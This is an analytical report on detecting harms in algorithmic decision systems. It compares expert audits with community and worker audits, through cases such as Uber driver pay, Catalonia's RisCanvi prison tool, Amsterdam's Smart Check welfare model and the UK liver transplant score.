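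The comparison must also count false alarms. Suppose the auditors submit 25 reports and the panel confirms 20, while the residents submit 45 and the panel confirms 15. The auditors raised five false alarms and the residents 30. If nine of the residents' confirmed harms would otherwise have been missed, and each report takes two hours to check, checking the residents' reports takes the city 90 hours, or ten hours for each new harm. That time would be well spent if one of those harms was causing families to lose their homes, but hard to justify if they were all spelling mistakes in a letter. The panel also needs a separate category for reports it can neither confirm nor reject, such as complaints about events that nobody recorded, so that they aren't counted as false alarms.

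Researchers could plant faults, as Rezk and colleagues did, though they should do so in a copy of the system so that no real applicant suffers. They would then know how many of these faults each side had missed. But researchers would plant the kinds of faults they can imagine, which probably favours the experts.

### Estimating how many harms both sides missed

If users and experts search the same system, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many harms both missed. Ecologists count animals with this method, called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many fish.

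Suppose the panel confirms 20 harms from the auditors and 15 from the residents, with six on both lists. The residents found 30% of the harms the auditors found. If they also found 30% of the harms the auditors missed, then their 15 harms are 30% of the total, which is 15 ÷ 0.3, or 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50.

| | Residents found | Residents missed | Total |
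|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors found | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Auditors missed | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The auditors found 20 of an estimated 50 harms, more than the residents did. The residents found 9 that the auditors had missed, which brings the total to 29 and leaves an estimated 21 that neither group found.

The estimate assumes that finding a harm on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Specialised searchers break this assumption. Suppose the system really has 36 harms, of which 27 show up mainly in the records and nine mainly in people's dealings with the office:

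| | Harms | Auditors found | Residents found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly in the records | 27 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Mainly in dealings with the office | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 50 harms, with 21 undiscovered, when only seven are undiscovered. The overlap is small because the two groups looked in different places, but a small overlap raises the formula's estimate whatever the cause. The more residents and auditors see different things, as critics argue they do, the more this method will overestimate the harms both have missed. If the lists had no harms in common, the formula would give no finite estimate.

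The formula underestimates the total number of harms when the searchers are similar. Suppose two teams of auditors find 20 harms each and have 14 in common. They have found 26 different harms, and the formula estimates a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 14, or about 29. A city that hired both teams could wrongly conclude that it had found nearly every harm. Both teams may have found the obvious harms and missed those their shared training did not prepare them to notice. The estimate is also too low if the teams share leads, and no version of the calculation can account for a harm that neither team had any chance of finding.

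The result also depends on how the panel matches the reports. One side may write that the office sends letters only in English, and the other that recent immigrants miss deadlines, and the panel must decide whether these are the same harm. If it had counted two such pairs as different harms, the overlap would have been four instead of six, and the estimated total would have been 75 instead of 50.

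Researchers can reduce the error from specialisation by making a separate estimate for each kind of harm. In the example this gives the right answers, 18 × 6 ÷ 4 = 27 and 2 × 9 ÷ 2 = 9. But dividing the harms this way soon leaves very small numbers. If the panel had matched only one harm in the second group instead of two, the estimate for that group would have doubled to 18. A city would learn more from the two lists than from the estimates, especially the nine harms that only residents reported, because it can investigate those one by one.

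## Audits that communities and workers run with data they collect

A complaint from one driver or one prisoner rarely shows how a system treats everyone in the same position. Some groups have therefore pooled their members' records and measured the system themselves, usually with help from researchers.

### From a shared complaint to a published audit

These audits start with a concern that a group shares, such as falling pay. The group turns the concern into a question it could answer with records, and then has to get those records.

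The law is often the best way to get data for an audit. Under European data protection law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, people can demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. This can include records they have never seen, such as scores. But each request covers one person, so hundreds of people may have to make one before anyone can compare the results.

Members can also donate records they already have, such as receipts or screenshots. On services that anyone can join, auditors can use test accounts, with either invented users or members who follow a script. This lets the auditors change one thing at a time.

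The group then pools the records, removes names and has someone analyse them. Members check the analyst's interpretation, because they often know what an unexplained column in a company's file means. Finally, the group publishes the results.

Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, has developed this approach since publishing its first guide in 2023. In their 2025 paper, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues add practical rules to their nine steps: getting written consent, replacing birth dates with ages, restricting access to individual records, and sharing the code so that others can repeat the analysis. They also advise the group to plan early for what will follow the audit, such as a lawsuit, and to set the audit's scope accordingly. This makes the findings more useful, but it also means the group chooses its questions partly to suit the lawsuit. Eticas' *Latest News* announces a 2026 guide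 with case studies from four countries over nearly a decade, though it gives the number of case studies as seven in one line and six in another.

### The audit of Uber's pay in Britain

Uber used to set British fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time and other factors, some undisclosed. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and barred drivers from asking.

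*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined how Uber drivers' pay changed. The researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers authorised the organisation to request their records from Uber, which typically sent 40 to 45 disorganised files for each driver. The researchers wrote software to join the files and remove names. The resulting dataset covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

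Before deciding what to measure, the auditors showed some simple charts to 15 drivers. The drivers wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept, whether they were spending more time waiting, and whether Uber offered them fewer trips because they refused badly paid ones. Without information on fares, one driver had asked a passenger, who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

The drivers also cared about which hours the researchers counted. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger and carrying one. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that working time also includes waiting with the app on, ready to accept a trip. When the drivers saw hourly pay charted both ways, they called the tribunal's version "the real line". Binns and colleagues therefore calculated both, adjusting for inflation but not deducting fuel, insurance or other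 costs:

| Hours counted | Pay per hour, year before dynamic pricing | Pay per hour, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition: travelling to and carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition: waiting time as well | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

An auditor who accepted Uber's definition would have found a small fall in pay and missed most of the drivers' loss. Both rows divide the same earnings by different hours, so together they imply that waiting rose from about 40% of drivers' time to about 47%. The tribunal's definition has a weakness too, because it counts the same idle hour against both companies when a driver waits with two companies' apps open.

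#### Uber's share of the fare

Before the audit, newspapers had reported that Uber sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. A spokesman replied that this was not the case "when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's share of each fare still averaged 25%, but the median had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and these losses pulled the average down.

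A stable average can also hide an increase in what Uber earns, because Uber took a larger share of the more expensive trips. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. They adjusted pay for inflation but don't say whether they adjusted these figures. British retail prices rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, so inflation may account for much of the increase.

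The two sides also calculate Uber's share differently. Suppose a fare is £20, Uber gives the passenger a £4 discount and the driver gets £14. Binns and colleagues put Uber's share at £6, because Uber chose to offer the discount. Uber would subtract the discount and report £2. Either method is defensible. Uber has shown drivers a weekly average since around the end of 2024, but a driver who sees only that average cannot tell how much of the difference comes from discounts.

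#### Whether pay became harder to predict

Drivers complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips in 2023. They conclude that dynamic pricing made the drivers' experience a poor guide to pay, at least for a while.

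Their other results make this doubtful. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on trips in 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on trips in 2024. If the old patterns had stopped working, these models should have failed too. The 2022 records may be the problem, since the fare column in Uber's files apparently changed meaning in February 2022 and changed back a year later. Companies control the format of the records they release, and an outside auditor may not know when it has changed.

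#### What one driver could have found alone

A driver could request her own records and calculate Uber's share of her fares. But if her hourly pay had fallen, she could not tell whether the cause was the new pricing, the hours she chose or a year of low demand in her area.

Drivers might not have been able to tell how the change affected pay by asking friends. Of the 114 drivers with records for every month of the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. In a random group of three of these drivers, there was a 46% chance that at least one had earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and did not differ clearly in experience or hours worked. The drivers who earned more had accepted somewhat more of the trips they were offered, which is consistent with the drivers' suspicion about refusals but does not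 prove it.

Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on matching trips and prices to individual drivers, partly based on their behavior. The more a company does this, the less a driver can learn about other drivers' pay from her own.

Binns and colleagues cite no earlier audit of British drivers' pay, so these findings don't show that a formal audit had missed anything. Uber already had the records and could have done the same calculations.

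Worker groups in the United States have run similar projects. Binns and colleagues borrowed parts of their design from the Shipt Calculator, which researchers built with workers' organisations to collect and share data on pay at the delivery company Shipt. Its data also showed that a new pay algorithm affected workers unevenly. FairFare collects drivers' data to estimate Uber's share of American fares, and influenced a Colorado law on what platforms must tell drivers. The British audit differs mainly in using access requests on a large scale, which Binns and colleagues believe no algorithm audit had done before. Such requests yield the company's own records, but Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators and get legal help to obtain them.

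### A prison risk tool with two audits

Catalonia has used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves or be violent in prison. Staff record up to 43 risk factors for each prisoner, and judges may see the result when they consider parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice official confirmed that the tool had no external audit in its first eleven years.

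Two audits of the algorithm used in Catalan prisons appeared in 2024. In January the data company Dribia reported on an analysis of official records. In June Eticas published an "adversarial" audit, meaning one that does not depend on the deployer's cooperation. It worked with Irídia, a prisoners' rights group, which identified the people to interview, won their trust and helped conduct the interviews. Eticas also compared the risk factors with public data on 3,600 people released in 2015, as Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*.

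The interviews produced the most useful findings. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues report that prisoners were the least aware of the tool. Prison workers said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* adds that staff changed fewer than 5% of the results. That could mean the tool is usually right or that staff defer to it, and the interviews are evidence that they defer.

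The formal audit missed this harm because it did not test for it. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) notes that its error analysis covers only the algorithm's results, not the procedures staff follow afterwards. Even perfect data on scores and reoffending would not show an auditor whether a psychologist felt free to overrule a score.

Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version of RisCanvi, whereas Eticas concluded that the tool did not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness. A tool can make similar errors in every group and still be unreliable, and Dribia's own figures suggest that RisCanvi is unreliable. The full version wrongly rated 10% of those who did not reoffend violently as high risk, and missed 72% of those who did. According to Dribia, the outcomes the tool predicts occur in only about 5% of prisoners.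 At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 prisoners would reoffend violently. The tool would rate 14 of them as high risk, along with about 94 people who would not reoffend violently, so roughly seven in eight high-risk ratings would be wrong. Dribia reported the problem and recommended at least reviewing the thresholds.

Dribia also found that RisCanvi's short screening version more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. Interviews would probably not have uncovered this harm, because a prisoner would not know that the tool had rated her risk too low, and a prison worker might remember one such case without seeing the pattern.

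Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the work on the tool, told Desmarais that RisCanvi reduces mistaken releases and had changed substantially since 2015. This is a fair objection to Eticas's statistics, which used data on people released that year, but it doesn't address the prison workers' account of how they use the scores.

### Age estimates for people with Down syndrome

Azul was a webcam tool that the insurer Zurich offered in Spain. It estimated a person's age, body mass index and smoking status from their face and suggested a price for life insurance. Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) compared 20 people who have Down syndrome with 20 people who don't, all aged between 19 and 32. Cedown Jerez, an association for people with Down syndrome, helped to recruit the first group.

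Azul's age estimates were wrong by an average of 7.2 years for people with Down syndrome and 4.5 years for people without it. The report describes a 24-year-old woman with Down syndrome whose age Azul estimated as 8, and a 23-year-old woman with Down syndrome whose age it estimated as 5. Nobody without Down syndrome got an estimate below 19.

These two cases come from a group of only eight women with Down syndrome and don't represent the overall result. According to the report, Azul tended to overestimate the ages of participants with Down syndrome, particularly the men. The report also states that errors in this group ranged from −14 to +21 years, which does not fit underestimates of 16 and 18 years.

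It is also unclear whether anyone would have paid the wrong price, because Eticas inferred the effect on prices from errors in Azul's estimates. Azul asked users to confirm those estimates before showing a price, so a user who noticed a wrong age could presumably object. A user with a learning disability may find it harder to spot or correct a mistake, but the audit did not test this.

Eticas then tested DeepFace, a free facial-analysis program, on photographs. The program identified 43% of women with Down syndrome as women, compared with 80% of women without it. The comparison photographs were of famous people, and the program's developers had trained its gender model mostly on pictures of celebrities, so some of the gap may exist because the women without Down syndrome were famous.

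Eticas found almost no earlier research on bias against people with Down syndrome, and cites no formal audit of Azul. An audit limited to sex and race would not have tested for this harm. Any user Azul mistook for a five-year-old could have noticed the mistake at once, but showing that Azul made larger errors for people with Down syndrome required comparing two groups.

### Ride-hailing prices in Spain

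Eticas has also begun to study whether companies such as Uber and Bolt charge more, or offer worse service, in Roma neighbourhoods. Their pricing systems use past travel patterns in very small areas, so poorer districts could be at a disadvantage even if ethnicity is not an input. Some Roma communities in Spain live in informal settlements that official records do not map, so an auditor who relied on those records could not test for this harm. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied the locations.

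The audit was still unfinished in January 2025, when Galdon-Clavell and colleagues described its design without giving results. Even a clear difference in prices would be hard to interpret. If the settlements are on the edge of a city, everyone there may wait longer because few drivers are nearby. Eticas would need to compare them with other districts that are equally remote and poor.

An experiment can separate these causes. In *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits sent 1,005 ride requests to drivers on a Hungarian carpooling platform, varying whether the passenger appeared to be Roma, disabled or neither. They found widespread discrimination against both groups. This method works well for testing drivers' decisions about passengers, but it cannot show whether a pricing algorithm treats a neighbourhood badly, because a researcher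 cannot assign neighbourhoods at random.

*(Un)Fairness in Mobility*, an earlier Eticas audit of ride-hailing, shows how easily an audit's headline findings can be wrong. It reports a correlation of 0.37 between price and income, "with higher fares in low-income areas", but a positive correlation normally means that fares are higher where incomes are higher. It also reports price-fixing on five of eight trips. Similar prices could be a sign of collusion, but competitors might also raise their prices at the same time because demand has risen, for example when a football match ends.

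### Volunteers, other causes and campaigning auditors

The 258 drivers in the Uber audit were a small fraction of about 100,000 in Britain, but their number matters less than how they came to take part. If the 114 drivers with complete records had been a random sample, the share who lost pay (82%) would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. But they were volunteers, and Binns and colleagues used records that arrived after dynamic pricing had begun, so drivers who were unhappy with it may have been more likely to join. If only half of all drivers had lost pay, but they were four times as likely to volunteer as the others, 80% of the volunteers would have lost pay, close to the audit's 82%.

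Binns and colleagues compared the age and sex of their drivers with other sources. The drivers were somewhat younger than private-hire drivers in general but similar in age to a random sample of Uber drivers from 2019. The sample therefore seems reasonably representative of Uber drivers by age, but it may still overrepresent drivers with grievances, since a grievance can lead people of any age to contact a workers' organisation.

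Some findings don't depend on which drivers volunteered their data. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips, and a few thousand records from any group of drivers would be enough to show this. The proportion of all drivers who lost pay is much less certain, because the volunteers may not be typical. Uber could settle that question by publishing the same figures for its whole workforce.

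Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Pay fell by 3% per hour of driving but by 14% per hour when waiting is included, so about four-fifths of the fall came from extra waiting. The drivers blamed the longer waits on a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. If they were right, Uber could have caused much of the loss through recruitment, even without changing how it set prices.

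The new pricing reached London first, so researchers could try to isolate its effect by comparing London drivers with drivers elsewhere before it spread. This audit had too few drivers outside London for that comparison, and the pricing spread after only a few months.

The third problem is that the people who run these audits often want a particular result. Worker Info Exchange campaigns and takes legal action for drivers. In El Periódico's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir* (2021), the founder of Eticas criticised RisCanvi's effect on prisoners from disadvantaged groups before Eticas had published its audit of the tool. Taxi Project, a partner in the earlier ride-hailing audit, represents a competing trade. It did its research to prepare legal complaints against the platforms, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation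 platforms*.

Campaigners' interests can affect which cases they put first and how strongly they word a conclusion. This doesn't make their findings false, and an auditor paid by the company has the opposite incentive. Campaigners may also be the only people willing to spend years obtaining the records. Eticas has described its work more modestly to Computer Weekly, saying that an outside audit "raises flags" and can invite action without having all the necessary information. That description fits the Azul audit better than the audit's own claim to have found a "deep-seated gender bias".

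Sceptical readers can judge the Uber audit more easily. Binns and colleagues published their code and data, reported hourly pay by both Uber's definition and the tribunal's, and confirmed that Uber's average share had not changed. They had chosen most of their measures with the drivers before the main analysis, although everyone had already seen some early charts. A group that wants to persuade the company as well as its own members could invite the company to comment on the measures before anyone looks at the data.

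## What bias tests and a citizens' council each found in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam is a rare case in which analysts and people on welfare both examined the same public system. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. It presented the plan to an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, tested the model for bias, and then tried it on real applicants. The case allows a comparison of what each group found and when, but not a fair test of the two methods, because the council heard presentations about an unfinished model while the analysts could study its scores.

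### What Smart Check predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and sends doubtful ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the first check, flag fewer people and be right more often. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

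Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a category that included honest mistakes as well as fraud. It combined 15 pieces of information into a risk score and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists data on applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which data produced a score.

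Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that staff had labelled more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Problems were therefore far more common in the training data than among the people the model would screen.

The city tested the model's fairness by comparing the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Officials rejected the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency.

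### The council's advice to stop

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, some of whom received benefits while others represented interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021, explaining the data, the bias analysis they had done so far and how caseworkers' jobs would change. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

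Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises the citizens' council's objections. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. They considered it disproportionate to process applicants' personal data in this way to find a small number of irregularities; in their letter, they put fraud at around 3% of applications. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. This last complaint was partly justified, since the elected city council only learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

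The developers accepted some of the criticism and removed age and reduced the number of variables, but they continued developing the model. Removing age does not guarantee equal error rates across ages, because savings and past benefits also tend to vary with age.

The later pilot shows why the 3% figure mattered to the council. Smart Check screened 1,582 applications and flagged 408. If 3% of the applications were fraudulent, that would be about 47. Even if the model had flagged all 47, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud.

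The city reasonably replied that honest mistakes matter too, because residents who receive too much may have to pay it back, and that caseworkers were already checking every application. In its register entry, the city listed proportionality among Smart Check's advantages, because a more accurate model would lead to fewer needless investigations. The city was comparing the model with its caseworkers, while the council was asking whether so little fraud could justify scoring everyone who applied for help.

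### The first test and the attempt to correct the bias

In May 2022, two months after the council's advice, the city's analysts ran the first model on recent applications. Staff re-examined the flagged cases to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
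|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The measures differ because staff had judged a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating (about 60%, going by these figures, compared with 47% of Dutch applications).

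The city could therefore have met its own standard and still left a large disparity. If it had cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch person whose application did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person in the same position.

People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

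The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model, and found that the existing process was biased too. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of Smart Check's bias.

The analysts then tried to correct the model by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of the method, in which the weights remove the link between a person's group and the outcome. Suppose the training data contain 600 Western and 400 non-Western applicants, and staff judged 240 of the first group and 260 of the second worth investigating. That is half of all applicants. If the rate were the same in both groups, there would be 300 such cases among Western applicants and 200 among non-Western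 ones. Each of these Western cases therefore gets a weight of 300/240, or 1.25, and each of the non-Western cases a weight of 200/260, or 0.77. Among the remaining cases, Western applicants get weights below 1 and non-Western applicants get weights above 1. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

On the earlier applications, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

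But a smaller gap between groups does not show that anyone is better off. Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on simulated data from two groups, one of which experienced an event, such as an illness, more often. Reweighting made the groups' rates of missed cases more equal, partly by making the model miss more cases in the group where the event was more common. When that group was a minority, this accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the gap. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. In a fraud model, a missed case spares someone an investigation, so the concern is that reweighting might shift wrongful flags onto another group.

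Among applicants who did not need investigating, the first model flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and the gap grew after the reweighting. The city did not know this because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. Lighthouse Reports found the disparity by asking the city to calculate errors for parents.

Rotterdam officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to test whether the city's own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, so journalists had to test it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the model ranked people partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and singled out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Amsterdam found its first model's bias in a trial that affected nobody, whereas Rotterdam had been using its model on real people. Despite the faults in Amsterdam's tests,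 this is a strong argument for testing for bias before deployment.

### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran the reweighted model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Staff reviewed each flag using a checklist meant to stop them from simply trusting the score, and decided whether to pass the case to an investigator. Applicants learned about the algorithm from the application form and could refuse to let it process their data. Çapkurt (2025) records in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that nobody refused. This does not show that applicants approved, since some may have missed the notice and others may have worried that refusing would look suspicious.

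Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The cause is unclear. Reweighting pushes a model towards flagging more Western applicants, but the reweighted model had produced nearly equal results on the earlier applications. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or staff may have judged the flags differently.

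Chance may also have contributed to the 22% gap between women and men. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, that gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A difference at least that large would appear about 13% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems fairer than saying that a pilot this size proved a new bias. The city had hoped to show that the model was fair, but the pilot did not show that either.

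Sources disagree about the model's efficiency. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. According to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation found that the model selected cases more effectively than caseworkers did, and Openresearch.amsterdam adds that false positives fell. Lighthouse Reports says Smart Check fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so its results can only be compared with caseworkers' selections from an earlier period.

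Lighthouse Reports thinks the model produced excess flags because its threshold was too low for a population with fewer problems than the training data. The city could have raised the threshold. The shift in bias would have been harder to fix because nobody knew what had caused it.

The city found all of this only because it measured again once the system was live. Before the pilot, it had stated in the register, based on its earlier tests, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

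### Why the city ended the project

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. He later told the elected city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot whose algorithm contained enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

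A technical session on the results took place in March 2024 at the request of two parties, GroenLinks and D66. On 17 April the elected council agreed with the alderman that the city should neither extend the pilot nor develop the model further. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

The staff who had built and run Smart Check were less sure that it had to end. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, later ruled out using AI again to assess welfare applicants, and said it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with such a complicated system.

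Çapkurt criticises the alderman's standard because nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and thinks it is more useful to ask how much bias is acceptable and how to keep it low. Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, which the Pulitzer Center lists among the bodies that approved the project, but the point is sound, since caseworkers could not meet the alderman's standard either.

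### Whether the council detected a harm

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the pilot's results. She said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed it.

The results are weak evidence that the council had detected a harm, because its warning about discrimination was broad enough to fit almost any outcome. The first test found bias against migrants and men, while the pilot pointed to bias against Dutch applicants and women, and either result would have seemed to confirm the warning. The council's most specific objection was to the use of age, but the developers removed age before the pilot, so the pilot could not test that objection. Only measurement could show which groups the errors affected, how large the gaps were, and that the direction of the bias had changed.

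The council's members have a better claim to have noticed discrimination by caseworkers. In the late 1970s, Van der Vliet helped found Women on Welfare, a group that drew attention to women's problems in the welfare system. She said the council had always maintained that the existing process was discriminatory, and the city's analysts did find that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men. But she said this after the results were known, and did not say which groups the council had believed were discriminated against.

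The council's objection about proportionality was a judgement about how much intrusion the model's benefits would justify, and the pilot could not have proved it right or wrong. If the model had made equal errors in every group and cut investigations by a quarter, the city would probably have kept it, but the council could still have objected to scoring every applicant to find a little fraud. The pilot's disappointing results did help the council's case by casting doubt on the model's benefits.

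None of the bias tests examined whether the project was justified. The city's other reviewers may well have considered it, since the city carried out a human rights assessment and consulted its data protection officer, the personal data commission and Deloitte. All of the advisers approved the project. If they did consider whether it was justified, the council reached the opposite answer rather than noticing something they had overlooked.

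Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended ending the project, so the objection was not limited to people with experience of welfare. He argued that the city had not shown enough need for the algorithm to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

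De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right that no redesign would have satisfied its members, but their distrust is common among people in their position. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower decision on benefits by a human and a faster one by AI with more wrongful refusals. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI than other people were. The others overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right of appeal increased trust only slightly. The surveys suggest that officials who have never claimed benefits may misjudge how claimants will see a system like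 Smart Check, though they do not show that Smart Check itself was harmful.

The two kinds of review could have helped each other more than they did. A council of benefit recipients could have chosen which groups the analysts compared. Parenthood was an obvious characteristic to test, because Amsterdam had used an older scoring system that counted it as a risk factor. The council could also have said in advance how many needless investigations it would tolerate for each serious error found, which would have given the pilot a standard to meet on proportionality as well as on bias.

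When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, though the city did not treat it as one. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, then postponed it several times. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). A ban would answer the Participation Council's objection to scoring applicants, but it would not correct the caseworkers' errors.

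## Health algorithms: what monitoring, researchers and patients each found

Amsterdam's Participation Council warned that Smart Check could discriminate, but there is no record that it predicted whom the model would harm. In 2015 a British patient group made a more specific prediction, that a planned score for allocating donated livers would underestimate how much younger people gain from a transplant. The score came into use in 2018, and there is now enough evidence to test the prediction.

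### How the liver score ranks patients

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which offers each liver to a named adult anywhere in the country. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half the total. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

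The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the scheme could have aimed to offer livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest afterwards, or to those who would gain the most extra life from the transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant chose the third goal. Its Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long the patient would live with the transplant and without it. The difference is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

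However, the score counts only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 27 extra years and the older one 12. Within the five-year limit, though, the younger patient gains only 2 years and the older one gains 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

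This order makes sense if another liver becomes available within the younger patient's three years, because both patients could then survive. The danger is that patients with higher scores keep joining the list. For most patients, time spent waiting does not raise the score.

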